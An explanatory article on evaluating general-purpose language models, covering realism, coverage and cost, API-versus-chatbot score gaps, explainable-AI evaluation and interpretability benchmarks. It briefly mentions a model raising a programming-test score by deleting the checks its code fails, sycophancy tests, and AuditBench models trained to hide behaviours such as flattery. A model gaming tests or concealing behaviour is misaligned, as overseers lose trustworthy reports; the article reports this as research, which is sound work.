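# Evaluating general-purpose language models across many uses: realism, coverage and cost

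## Why is a general-purpose model hard to evaluate?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. The best-known ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose models, meaning that their developers offer them for many uses instead of building them for one task. Evaluating a model means gathering evidence about how well it works. Developers do this before a release, companies do it before building a product on someone else's model, and government institutes do it on the public's behalf.

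Earlier language systems mostly had one task, so testers knew what to test, even though measuring quality was never easy. To test a translation system, they collected sentences, asked professional translators to translate them and measured how closely the system's output matched the translators' versions. But two good translations can share few words, and as Liao and Xiao (2023) point out in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, the quality of generated text has many aspects and depends on the context.

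A general-purpose model is hard to evaluate because people use it in many types of situation, called downstream uses, and good results in one are weak evidence about the next. In the same minute, it may draft an email for one person, write code for another and answer a third who is worried about a rash. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists search engines, content moderation, programming tools and assistants for medicine, finance and law among the products that now run on language models. The users it lists range from students with homework to people looking for mental health support. The models also affect some people who don't use them themselves, such as a patient whose doctor uses one to take clinical notes. One early response was to combine existing tests. BIG-bench, a collection from 2022, brought together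 more than 200 tasks that researchers had used on specialised systems. This made the test broader, but the tasks researchers had studied may differ from the ones people bring to the model.

### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as 500 school arithmetic problems with an answer key. An *item* is one of those tasks: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey?" A *run* is one attempt at one item. An evaluator who puts the train question to a model three times has three runs, and the answers may differ. They can differ even when the evaluator turns off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.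 The Network traces part of this variation to the way a provider's computers process requests in batches, and advises evaluators to run each item several times.

An *agent* is a model that works through many steps with tools. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest train to Lyon next Friday opens a browser, searches, compares fares and reports back. Software called the *scaffold* shows the model the web page, carries out the click the model chooses and then prompts it for the next step. The same model can succeed in one scaffold and fail in another, so an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together.

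A letter of complaint can't be checked against an answer key the way arithmetic can. For open-ended output like this, evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. It might score the letter out of five against a written list of criteria. This is fast and cheap, but the judge can also make mistakes, which affect the measurement.

A *proxy* is a cheaper task or measure used in place of the one that matters. For example, the number of words a translation shares with a professional's version is a proxy for its quality. Nearly all testing relies on proxies, and they mislead when the score stops reflecting performance on the real task. A model can raise its score on a programming test by deleting the checks that its code fails, which leaves the program broken. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes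 a more gradual problem, in which evaluators who decide to automate grading drift towards qualities that a machine can score easily and away from those they set out to measure.

### One model behind many products

A wrong evaluation of a general-purpose model can mislead everyone who builds on it, whereas a wrong evaluation of a translation system misleads the people who buy translation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term homogenisation for this reliance of many applications on the same technology, and traces its growth in three stages. Many applications came to share the same learning algorithms in the 1990s, the same neural network designs in the 2010s, and the same trained models after 2018. By 2021 nearly every leading language system was adapted from one of a few models. Any improvement or defect in a shared model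 spreads to all the products built on it.

Models serve many purposes largely because they are very expensive to train and need many uses to earn back that cost, as Bommasani, Creel and colleagues note in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They report that people had downloaded BERT, a Google language model, 24 million times in a single month. The paper's title refers to a worry that Kleinberg and Raghavan set out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). If all employers screen applicants with the same algorithm, a person it happens to rate badly is shut out of every job, whereas separate judgements would have given that person several chances.

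Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so one can't be relied on to catch what another misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. With three wrong options to choose from, models that erred at random would match a third of the time. Mistakes coincided more when the two models came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate, even across companies. Some of this overlap surely comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but it makes a second model less useful as a check whatever the cause.

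Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, this overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants by lottery. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because 20 firms with perfect judgement would all have picked the same people and left out 75%.

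*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) needs even more careful interpretation. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement) between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation. On questions that split evenly between yes and no, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would reach 0.75. The multiple-choice result is therefore more reliable.

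### Who reads the results

Readers want different things from an evaluation. A developer wants to know whether the new version beats the old one and what to fix next. A product team wants to know whether the model will work in its product, for its customers. Buyers must choose between suppliers, often without the staff to run tests themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators need evidence that someone else could confirm by repeating the test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires evaluations to show that their results are reproducible and hold outside the test.

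Even two buyers who want the same product may disagree about what a good result is. When choosing a model to screen job applications, one firm may fear missing a strong candidate and accept some weak ones on the shortlist, while another has too few interviewers and wants the weak ones removed. Neither firm can tell from a single accuracy figure whether the model suits it, because accuracy combines both kinds of error.

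Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks at work. Academic researchers mostly found public benchmarks a suitable measure of progress. People in product and policy roles often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, even when their own organisation had built them for a specific task. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, but it makes sense that low scores would carry more weight. A model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail the hard version too, whereas passing the easy version is much weaker evidence that it will pass the hard one.

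Van der Maden (2026) interviewed another 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* and found a further problem, which is that product teams that gathered evaluation data often could not work out from it what to change. Their methods started with the "vibe check", in which someone tries the model and forms an impression. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) addresses the variety of uses with a procedure for each organisation to design an assessment around its own goals. This helps an organisation that knows its use and can pay for the work, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to consider thousands of uses, most of them controlled by other people.

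### The sociotechnical gap

The complaint that a system does well on paper but disappoints in use is older than language models. In 2000 Mark Ackerman, a human-computer interaction researcher, considered why software for groups of people working together so often suited them badly. He argued that human activity is flexible and nuanced, while a program needs rules fixed in advance. For example, a person can easily tell one colleague the reason for an absence, tell another only the dates and stay vague with a third, but an office calendar offers only "public" and "private". Ackerman called the distance between what people need in a situation and what a technical system supports the sociotechnical gap, and he held that no design would ever close it completely.

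He proposed that designers proceed with what he called first-order approximations, which are workable solutions that meet part of the need, with the gaps stated openly.

Liao and Xiao apply this idea to evaluation. They argue that evaluating a model should measure the gap between the model and the people who use it, and so help narrow it. In their view, researchers must study what people need in the various downstream uses, sort those needs into categories that a tester can work with, and develop methods that estimate how well a model meets them. Each method is an approximation in Ackerman's sense, a proxy whose limits the evaluator should declare. Liao and Xiao rate the methods on two scales, how closely a test matches the situation of use and how closely its measure matches what people in that situation require.

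A serious alternative, which Liao and Xiao consider, is to test general abilities such as reasoning and command of language, much as schools and employers test people. If a few abilities explained success in every use, nobody would need to test thousands of uses one by one. Liao and Xiao reply that standardised tests for people rest on a long line of research into how well they predict later success, that critics still fault them for failing people with unusual backgrounds, and that models affect people in ways quite unlike human intelligence. Their reply puts the burden of proof on those who rely on ability scores, but such scores might still predict usefulness. That is an empirical question, and their position paper includes no experiment. A hospital study cited by Hardy and colleagues gives reason for caution. Five AI tools had earned good accuracy figures on data labelled by experts,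 but none matched those figures in use at a US hospital.

Liao and Xiao develop their argument using one example, in which a model summarises earlier email or chat messages so that a person can reply. The summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand, and be useful for writing the next message, a quality they call actionability. They chose these three requirements for the example and assume that a study of users would support them.

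A summary can fail in three separate ways. For example, a woman might return from a week's leave to forty messages about a colleague's farewell dinner. The group has moved the dinner from Thursday to Friday, and someone has asked her to book the table by noon. A summary that omits the new date misses an important point, and one that packs all forty messages into a single dense paragraph is hard to understand. "The group discussed the dinner and settled on Friday" is accurate and clear, but it doesn't tell her that everyone is waiting for her to book the table. A grader who sees only the messages and the summary could catch the first two failures, but to catch the third, the grader has to know who is reading and what she needs to do next.

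An evaluator wants realism (test conditions close to those of actual use), coverage (the share of the model's uses that the evaluation represents), precision and low cost, but these goals conflict. Suppose the budget pays human graders to mark 1,000 outputs as good or bad. If all 1,000 are message summaries and about half are good, the result has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the evaluator spreads them evenly over fifty uses, each use gets 20 outputs and a margin of about 22 points, too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one. If the evaluator instead watches people answer their own messages, the test is more realistic, but each observation takes far longer and the budget covers far fewer than 1,000. An LLM judge would allow more observations on the same budget, but it would replace the person with a proxy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,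 Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep tests close to real conditions and to control costs, but it does not say what to prioritize when resources are limited.

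## What makes a test realistic?

Social scientists faced the same conflict long before language models existed, because they must choose between watching people in their own surroundings and measuring them exactly somewhere else. *Methodology Matters* (1995), by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, names three qualities that researchers want from a study. *Realism* is how closely the situation studied matches the one they want to know about. *Precision* is how exactly they can measure behaviour and control what else might affect it. *Generality* is the range of people and settings to which the findings apply. McGrath argued that no study can maximise all three, since the steps that raise one tend to lower the others.

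Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether message summaries help people reply. In a laboratory experiment, the evaluator might bring sixty people to an office, give everyone the same forty messages about the farewell dinner, give half the people a summary as well, and time everyone's replies. If the people with summaries finish sooner, the summaries are probably the reason, because little else differed. But the participants don't know the colleague who is leaving and won't be embarrassed if the table isn't booked.

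In a field study, the evaluator could add the summaries to one firm's chat software for a month and observe the staff. The messages and consequences would be real, but the measurements would be harder to interpret, since a slow reply may come from a bad summary or a busy morning. The results also may not apply to other firms. A survey of 2,000 users at many firms would cover far more people, but they would answer from memory and only about the few things the evaluator thought to ask.

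McGrath ranked the laboratory experiment highest for precision, the field study highest for realism and the sample survey highest for generality, on a page that Mutlu reproduces in *Methodological Choices*, a set of lecture slides on human-computer interaction. He placed judgement studies, in which people rate material that the researcher gives them, next to the laboratory experiment. Most human grading of model output is of this kind, so it offers precise comparisons, but under conditions somewhat different from real use. McGrath concluded that every method is flawed but that the flaws differ, which is a reason to combine methods.

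The conflict can sometimes be avoided. The laboratory experiment would be more realistic if it used messages that people really sent instead of invented ones, and everyone could still receive the same forty messages. To find improvements like this, an evaluator has to ask which part of the test is unrealistic.

### Setting, materials and response

Psychologists use the term *ecological validity* for how far a test result holds in the real situation. Mark Schmuckler, a developmental psychologist, proposed in 2001 that researchers should judge it separately for the setting, the materials (called stimuli) and the response they measure. A study can do well on one of these and badly on another. Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, illustrates the three aspects with research on aggression in children, which might be realistic because it takes place in a school yard during free play, because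 it examines the exchanges that lead up to a fight, or because it records the aggressive act itself.

In the message example, the setting is a woman just back from leave, reading on her phone between meetings while a group waits for her reply. A paid rater at a desk with no reply to write is in a different setting. The materials are forty messages in which people joke, interrupt and change their minds, so that "Thursday" in an early message is wrong by the end. Many summarisation benchmarks use news articles, where later statements rarely overturn earlier ones. The response that matters is whether she books the table by noon, but a benchmark may record only how many words the summary shares with a reference version. An evaluator could make the materials realistic by collecting real group chats and still not measure whether the reader makes the booking.

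People who take part in a test can help judge how realistic it is. *That's just typical!*, a study of couples who discussed stress in a laboratory, asked the partners how the conversation compared with those they had at home. Evaluators could similarly ask raters how the messages they read in a test compare with those they see elsewhere.

Calling a test realistic also requires saying which situation it should resemble. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, complain that psychologists dismiss experiments as lacking ecological validity without saying which situation they have in mind. They trace the habit to a nineteenth-century dispute between Edward Thorndike and Wesley Mills. Thorndike studied how cats learn by shutting them in boxes that opened when they pushed a latch, and Mills objected that the boxes were unnatural. Thorndike replied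 that Mills had not named anything concretely wrong with the boxes.

Holleman and colleagues argue that researchers should name the specific context they study instead of referring to "the real world". For example, they think a study of how often people look at each other while baking a cake together is evidence about attention during cake-baking and should be described that way. Similarly, group chats between friends are realistic material for testing a chat assistant but poor material for testing a tool that summarises a law firm's correspondence.

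### Changing only the setting

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the setting matters when the questions and scoring stay the same. Evaluators usually reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another. Most people instead use a chat product such as the ChatGPT website, where the provider adds hidden instructions and sometimes memory, web search and filters.

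The Stanford team sent the same questions both ways to seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) between March and May 2026. Six of the nine benchmarks tested general abilities such as arithmetic, common sense and school science. Sending questions through a chat website is slow, so for these six the team used metabench, which condenses them from 28,659 items to 858. The other three benchmarks tested social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to take the user's side.

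The team ran each item five times through each channel, starting a new chat for every run. They turned off memory and personalisation, as well as tools such as web search in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not turn off Gemini's search, so they added an instruction not to use it. They submitted each question through both channels within seconds, in case a provider updated its model in between. Then they stripped the formatting from the answers and graded both sets with the same software.

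All seven systems scored lower in the chat product than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also less consistent in the chat product, where two runs on the same item were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 88.9% through the API but about 84% in ChatGPT, lower than the 85.7% the older GPT 5.3 Instant scored through the API.

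The size of the gap depended heavily on the benchmark. On school science questions it was 0.3 points, so an API score describes the product well there. On sycophancy it was about 12 points, and the average over the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4. Each sycophancy item had two versions in which a person describes a dispute, with the second reversing who was in the wrong. A model lost marks if it sided with the person both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% on this test through the API and 44.2% in the chat product. Some models did better in the product on some tests. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored slightly better on the social bias test in ChatGPT than through the API.

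The ranking of the seven systems changed too. The correlation between the API ranking and the product ranking averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks (1 would mean the same order). On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it was 0.11, but all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, so small differences could reorder them. On the test of factual reliability, where scores ran from 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. A buyer can probably rely on a large lead in an API ranking, but not on a lead of one or two points.

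Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the product through the API. For five of the systems, they added versions of the hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. This made the answers about as inconsistent as the product's but barely changed the accuracy gap, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures count differences in either direction, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average.) Varying the randomness of the model's word choice, which they tested on four models and two benchmarks, had no significant effect on accuracy. Varying the amount of reasoning made a difference in one of eight comparisons. An outside evaluator therefore has no dependable way to turn an API test into a product test by adjusting the settings.

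The audit can't show that the setting caused the whole gap. Providers don't generally disclose which version of a model answers in the chat product, so the team used names and documentation to match each product to the closest API model. If some versions differed, part of the gap is a difference between models. This matters much less to a buyer than to someone trying to explain the gap, because the buyer gets the product's performance either way. The team also tested only one subscription tier per provider and switched off the memory and search that many people leave on, so the gap in everyday use could be larger or smaller.

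### Two scales for comparing methods

Liao and Xiao rate methods on two scales that correspond to Schmuckler's dimensions. *Context realism*, the match with the situation of use, roughly covers his setting and materials dimensions. *Requirement realism*, the match with what people in that situation need, corresponds to his response dimension. The scales draw partly on explainable AI, where researchers had already graded their tests by how far each one replaces real users and real tasks. The table shows roughly where Liao and Xiao's discussion places each method, using message summaries as the example.

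| Method | What happens | Context realism | Requirement realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benchmark | Software compares summaries with one reference version | Low | Low |
| Benchmark tied to a scenario | Software scores summaries of a stated kind of text on several qualities | Higher, if the scenario matches a real use | Higher, if users need those qualities |
| Generic human ratings | People rate summaries for qualities such as fluency | Low | Medium |
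| Ratings within a described situation | Raters first read who needs the summary and why | Medium | Medium or higher |
| Simulated use | A program or an expert plays the reader | Medium, but varies widely | Medium, but varies widely |
| Controlled study | People use summaries to answer messages that the researcher supplies | High | High |
| Field study | People use summaries of their own messages | Highest | Potentially highest |

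Liao and Xiao's example of a benchmark tied to a scenario is HELM, a large collection that labels each test with its task, subject area and language, such as summarising news in English. HELM also reports six measures besides accuracy, including robustness and bias. Liao and Xiao welcome this but argue that HELM should have based its scenarios on what people do with models, not on tasks researchers had already studied. They also doubt that a product team gains much from seeing every measure for every use without being told which measures matter for its own use.

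Generic human ratings capture more qualities than a single accuracy figure, but a rater who knows nothing about the reader can't judge whether a summary is actionable. Liao and Xiao suggest borrowing a technique from HCI surveys and first giving raters a short story in which they have been away for a week, their group is planning a dinner, and they have to reply before noon. This costs very little, but their paper doesn't test whether such ratings come closer to the judgement of people reading their own messages.

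In the controlled and field studies, people use the summaries for a purpose, so the evaluator can measure what people achieve with them as well as what they think of them. A field study can also reveal needs that nobody had listed. For example, users may want the summaries mainly to decide which conversations to ignore, so an evaluator who timed their replies would have measured the wrong thing.

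Views of what people need from technology have changed over time. Liao and Xiao cite a review of more than seventy years of evaluation in human-computer interaction. Evaluators first looked at how often a machine failed, then at its processing speed, how well users performed with it, how easy it was to use, and finally how people felt about using it. An evaluator could apply any of these criteria to language models, and different criteria may favor different systems.

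### Testing without users

HCI researchers also developed methods that involve no users, mostly because companies weren't running user tests. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) cites a survey of Danish companies that developed software. Only 6% asked users to think aloud while trying the product, and none ran any other kind of user test.

Nielsen and Molich studied a cheaper method, *heuristic evaluation*, in which people inspect a design using a short list of principles. Their list had nine, including "speak the user's language" and "provide clearly marked exits". In four experiments, groups of 34 to 77 students or computer professionals inspected telephone and information systems, and the average person found 51%, 38%, 26% and 20% of the known problems. Because different people found different problems, the combined reports of three to five people covered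 many more of them.

Some problems were much easier to spot than others. In one design, the system erased the telephone number the user had just typed, and 95% of the evaluators noticed. Only 12% noticed that a bus information line organised some of its information by the company's internal departments instead of by bus number. The second problem is harder to spot because the evaluator has to think about what a passenger knows, much as a grader has to know that the woman is expected to book the table. The list of known problems came from the researchers and the evaluators, and no user tests confirmed it, which weakens the percentages. Nielsen and Molich advised against relying on the method alone.

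Maguire and Isherwood's later paper, *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods*, suggests that user testing and heuristic evaluation, a form of inspection, find somewhat different problems. They assigned sixteen people to each method to look for problems with websites. Heuristic evaluation found nearly five times as many, but the problems from user testing were slightly more severe on average.

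In a related method, the cognitive walkthrough, an expert goes through a task step by step and asks whether a user would know what to do next. Liao and Xiao think something similar could work for language models, especially for discovering a model's limitations and risks. A designer or a specialist who knows the users well would act out their part.

A *cognitive model* goes further and replaces the user with a calculation. The best-known success came when New England Telephone was considering new workstations for its operators. Its parent company estimated that saving one second per call would be worth $3 million a year. The new design needed fewer keystrokes and displayed information faster, so a simple calculation predicted that calls would be almost 20% shorter. In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) instead broke each type of call into small steps of listening, talking,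 reading and typing, many of which overlap, and worked out which steps determined the total time. From this they predicted that the new workstation would be slower.

A four-month trial with 72,450 real calls confirmed the prediction that the new workstation would be slower. It would have cost almost $2 million a year in extra time, which at the company's own rate is about two-thirds of a second per call. According to *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* (1995), very few of the saved keystrokes affected the steps that determined the length of a call. For example, typing less doesn't shorten a call if the operator types while the customer is still talking. The same chapter reports that everyone who used the new workstation preferred it, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured buying it even though calls took longer.

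Gray and colleagues explain that such predictions succeed when expert users carry out a routine task and make few errors. The operators handled hundreds of calls a day using well-practised procedures. Replying to forty messages about a dinner involves much more choice, and two people may do it in entirely different ways, so a similar model of that task would have far less regular behaviour to base predictions on.

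Liao and Xiao conclude from this work that the designers of any stand-in should base it on studies of actual users, check it against data from them, and state where it applies and what it leaves out. Cheap methods are easiest to justify early in development, when the aim is to discard weak options and find obvious problems, or when the claim is modest. A researcher presenting a new algorithm may reasonably use a cheap test, but Liao and Xiao consider it irresponsible for an organisation to release a model widely based on cheap tests alone. They recommend that evaluators work "from the downstream up", using field studies to decide what human raters should look for and to check the quality of their ratings.

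### Resemblance and prediction

Neuropsychologists, who test patients to learn how they will cope at home, distinguish two kinds of ecological validity. *EPELI*, a paper on a virtual reality test of everyday tasks, calls them verisimilitude, which is how closely a test resembles the real situation, and veridicality, which is how well its results predict performance there. A test can have the second without the first. For example, an eye chart looks nothing like a road, but a driver who can't read it will probably miss road signs.

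*Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* points out that verisimilitude is judged rather than measured. The same is true of a test's position on Liao and Xiao's two scales. If a test is high on both, there is good reason to expect it to predict what happens in use, but someone still has to check that it does.

The case for testing general abilities such as reasoning depends on this distinction, because a reasoning test may resemble none of a model's uses and still predict success in many of them. Artificial tests also allow more precise conclusions, because simplified materials give the researcher more control. *Simplicity and validity in infant research* makes this argument in defence of showing babies simple animations instead of everyday scenes. If a model fails to work out a restaurant bill from a long group chat, it may have misread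 the chat or added wrongly. Testing it on the bare sum would show whether it can add.

Liao and Xiao call it problematic, even irresponsible, to organise evaluation around such abilities without considering how models work in real contexts, but their objections don't settle whether ability scores predict usefulness. The Stanford audit gives some reason to doubt that they do. Scores on several ability tests changed when the same questions went through a different channel, and a real use usually differs from a benchmark in much more than the channel.

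Liao and Xiao also point to a 2024 proposal by Liu and colleagues to validate benchmarks the way educational researchers validate exams, by collecting evidence of success and failure from downstream uses and checking whether the scores predict it. This could give people the reason to trust ability tests that supporters of those tests want. But evaluators would first have to measure outcomes in at least a sample of the real uses, which is the expensive work that general tests were meant to avoid.

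## What did explainable AI learn about cheap substitutes for human use?

Researchers in explainable AI have done some of this expensive work. They develop methods that help people understand why a model produced an output, for example by listing the facts that raised a loan applicant's risk score. Testers can check a risk model by waiting to see who repays, but they usually can't check an explanation against the true cause of an output, because that cause is unknown. Liao and Xiao add that people want explanations for a practical purpose, such as fixing the model or deciding whether to follow its advice. An explanation that helps nobody is therefore poor even if it scores well on a formal measure, so researchers had to ask early on which cheap measures could replace trials with users.

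### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real task. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people who may not be experts do a simplified task. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and scores explanations with a formula.

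Fraud checks at an online shop can illustrate all three. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large merchant whose model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most purchases that score under 500 and rejects those above 617, and human analysts review the ones in between. An explanation shows the analyst the six facts that moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

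The formal test needs only a computer, so it is cheap enough to run on every purchase on record. An evaluator could remove the six facts from the model's input and measure how much the score changes. A faithful explanation should list facts the model relied on, so removing them should change the score. But the test doesn't measure whether the explanation helps the analyst, who may have noticed all six facts already.

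In a simplified task, the evaluator could pay online workers, who need no training, a few dollars each to look at a purchase and its explanation and guess the model's score. But real analysts never have to guess the score, because it is on their screen.

In the full test, analysts review purchases with and without explanations, and the evaluator measures what the merchant cares about, which is how much money their decisions lose and how long they take. The test requires confidential records, purchases whose true status is known, and the time of experts, who may be scarce (the organisation that worked with Amarasinghe and colleagues had three).

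Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend formal measures mainly for kinds of explanation that human experiments have already validated, but also accept them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. They leave open which measures predict success in which applications. To find out, they propose recording users' performance in a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, and then looking for tasks with similar needs. Completing the table would be very expensive because every cell would require its own experiment in a real application.

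### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a common simplified task with the actual decision it stands in for. They showed online workers 24 photographs of meals and asked, for example, whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Its answers came with an explanation, either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients.

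In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. Those 65 saw each kind of explanation for half of the photographs.

When people predicted the AI's answers, 62% preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, but when they made their own decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. Accuracy on the simplified prediction task was 64% with either explanation, but a difference appeared in people's own decisions. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, the explanation they trusted more.

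Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the answer. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them study the explanations, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task.

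The team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But the decision task was fairly artificial, since the workers judged photographs for a few dollars and would not eat the meals. The experiment shows that results from a simplified task can be misleading about a slightly more realistic one, but it does not show what happens in a real application.

### Explanations for fraud analysts

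Amarasinghe and colleagues tested a real application. Three analysts reviewed 500 past purchases under each of seven conditions. Three of the conditions each used a popular explanation method (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME). Two others were placebos, one listing random facts and the other listing useless facts such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the merchant would lose through wrong decisions. The team estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, because it brings surcharges and attracts more fraud. They estimated that blocking an honest $100 purchase costs about $80, given that half of the customers pay another way and most come back. Analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague, which counted as a correct decision but added ten minutes.

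| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds |
| Details, score and random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
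| Details, score and useless facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

The score made analysts faster, largely because they passed on 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%. The explanations did not significantly improve revenue or accuracy over the score alone, and two of the three methods made analysts significantly slower. Useless facts led to the same loss as TreeSHAP. Even so, analysts felt surer of their decisions with the real explanations. With LIME they were sure of 36% of them, compared with 24% with the score alone, although the loss was highest with LIME.

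The study could have missed a small benefit because each condition included only about 75 frauds. Practice may also explain some of the speed the analysts gained with the score, because they saw the details alone first, then the score, then the explanations.

An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues (2021), with the same analysts and merchant, found more benefit from explanations. Analysts became less accurate when they saw the score, but recovered much of the lost accuracy when they also saw explanations. That study also used real experts and real purchases, but it raised the share of fraud from 15% to 50%, gave analysts no senior colleague to turn to and counted all errors equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The choice of measure does matter. In their data, adding the score raised accuracy by almost 6 percentage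 points but cut the loss by only 0.6, because analysts blocked fewer honest purchases but missed about as many frauds as before.

### Formal measures inside language models

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models also lack an answer key, because nobody has a true list of the concepts inside a model. One of their main tools is a separate network called a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites that list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature matches something a person would recognise, such as French text. They have mostly judged autoencoders by two formal measures: how few features the autoencoder uses at a time, and how exactly those features reproduce the original numbers.

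*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on these measures and on others closer to practical use, such as removing some biology knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. The rankings differed between the two kinds of measure. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of detail, reproduced the numbers slightly less accurately than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical settings.

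Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite he had helped to build and found some of the newer measures faulty. Scores on two measures of how cleanly the features separate concepts could get worse as training continued, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Both measures had favoured the Matryoshka design, but it also led on another test of separation that held up better, so the audit weakens the earlier finding without overturning it. The steadiest measure was the old one, the autoencoder's error in reproducing its input, which shows that a measure can be precise but of little help in judging practical use.

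Random controls are useful here, as they were with the fraud analysts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that random autoencoders have matched trained ones on two standard kinds of test. When both score equally well on a test, a good score is poor evidence that training found anything meaningful.

Two other projects tested whether such tools help someone investigate a model, with an AI agent as the investigator. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to hide behaviours such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and measured how often the agent identified the behaviour. Full runs were expensive, so while developing the tools they used a cheaper test of whether a tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often didn't help the agent. In one case, summaries of test conversations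 directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Agents given these summaries succeeded in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat with the model.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) moved from planted behaviours to ones that arise naturally. For example, the model Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent read the original conversation and judged whether an edit like this would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that had helped to find planted behaviours gave it no advantage. One likely reason is that a planted behaviour shows up inside the model as something foreign to the conversation, while the cause of a natural mistake is already in the text. The tools often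 detected both the cause and the mistake, but almost never the connection between them.

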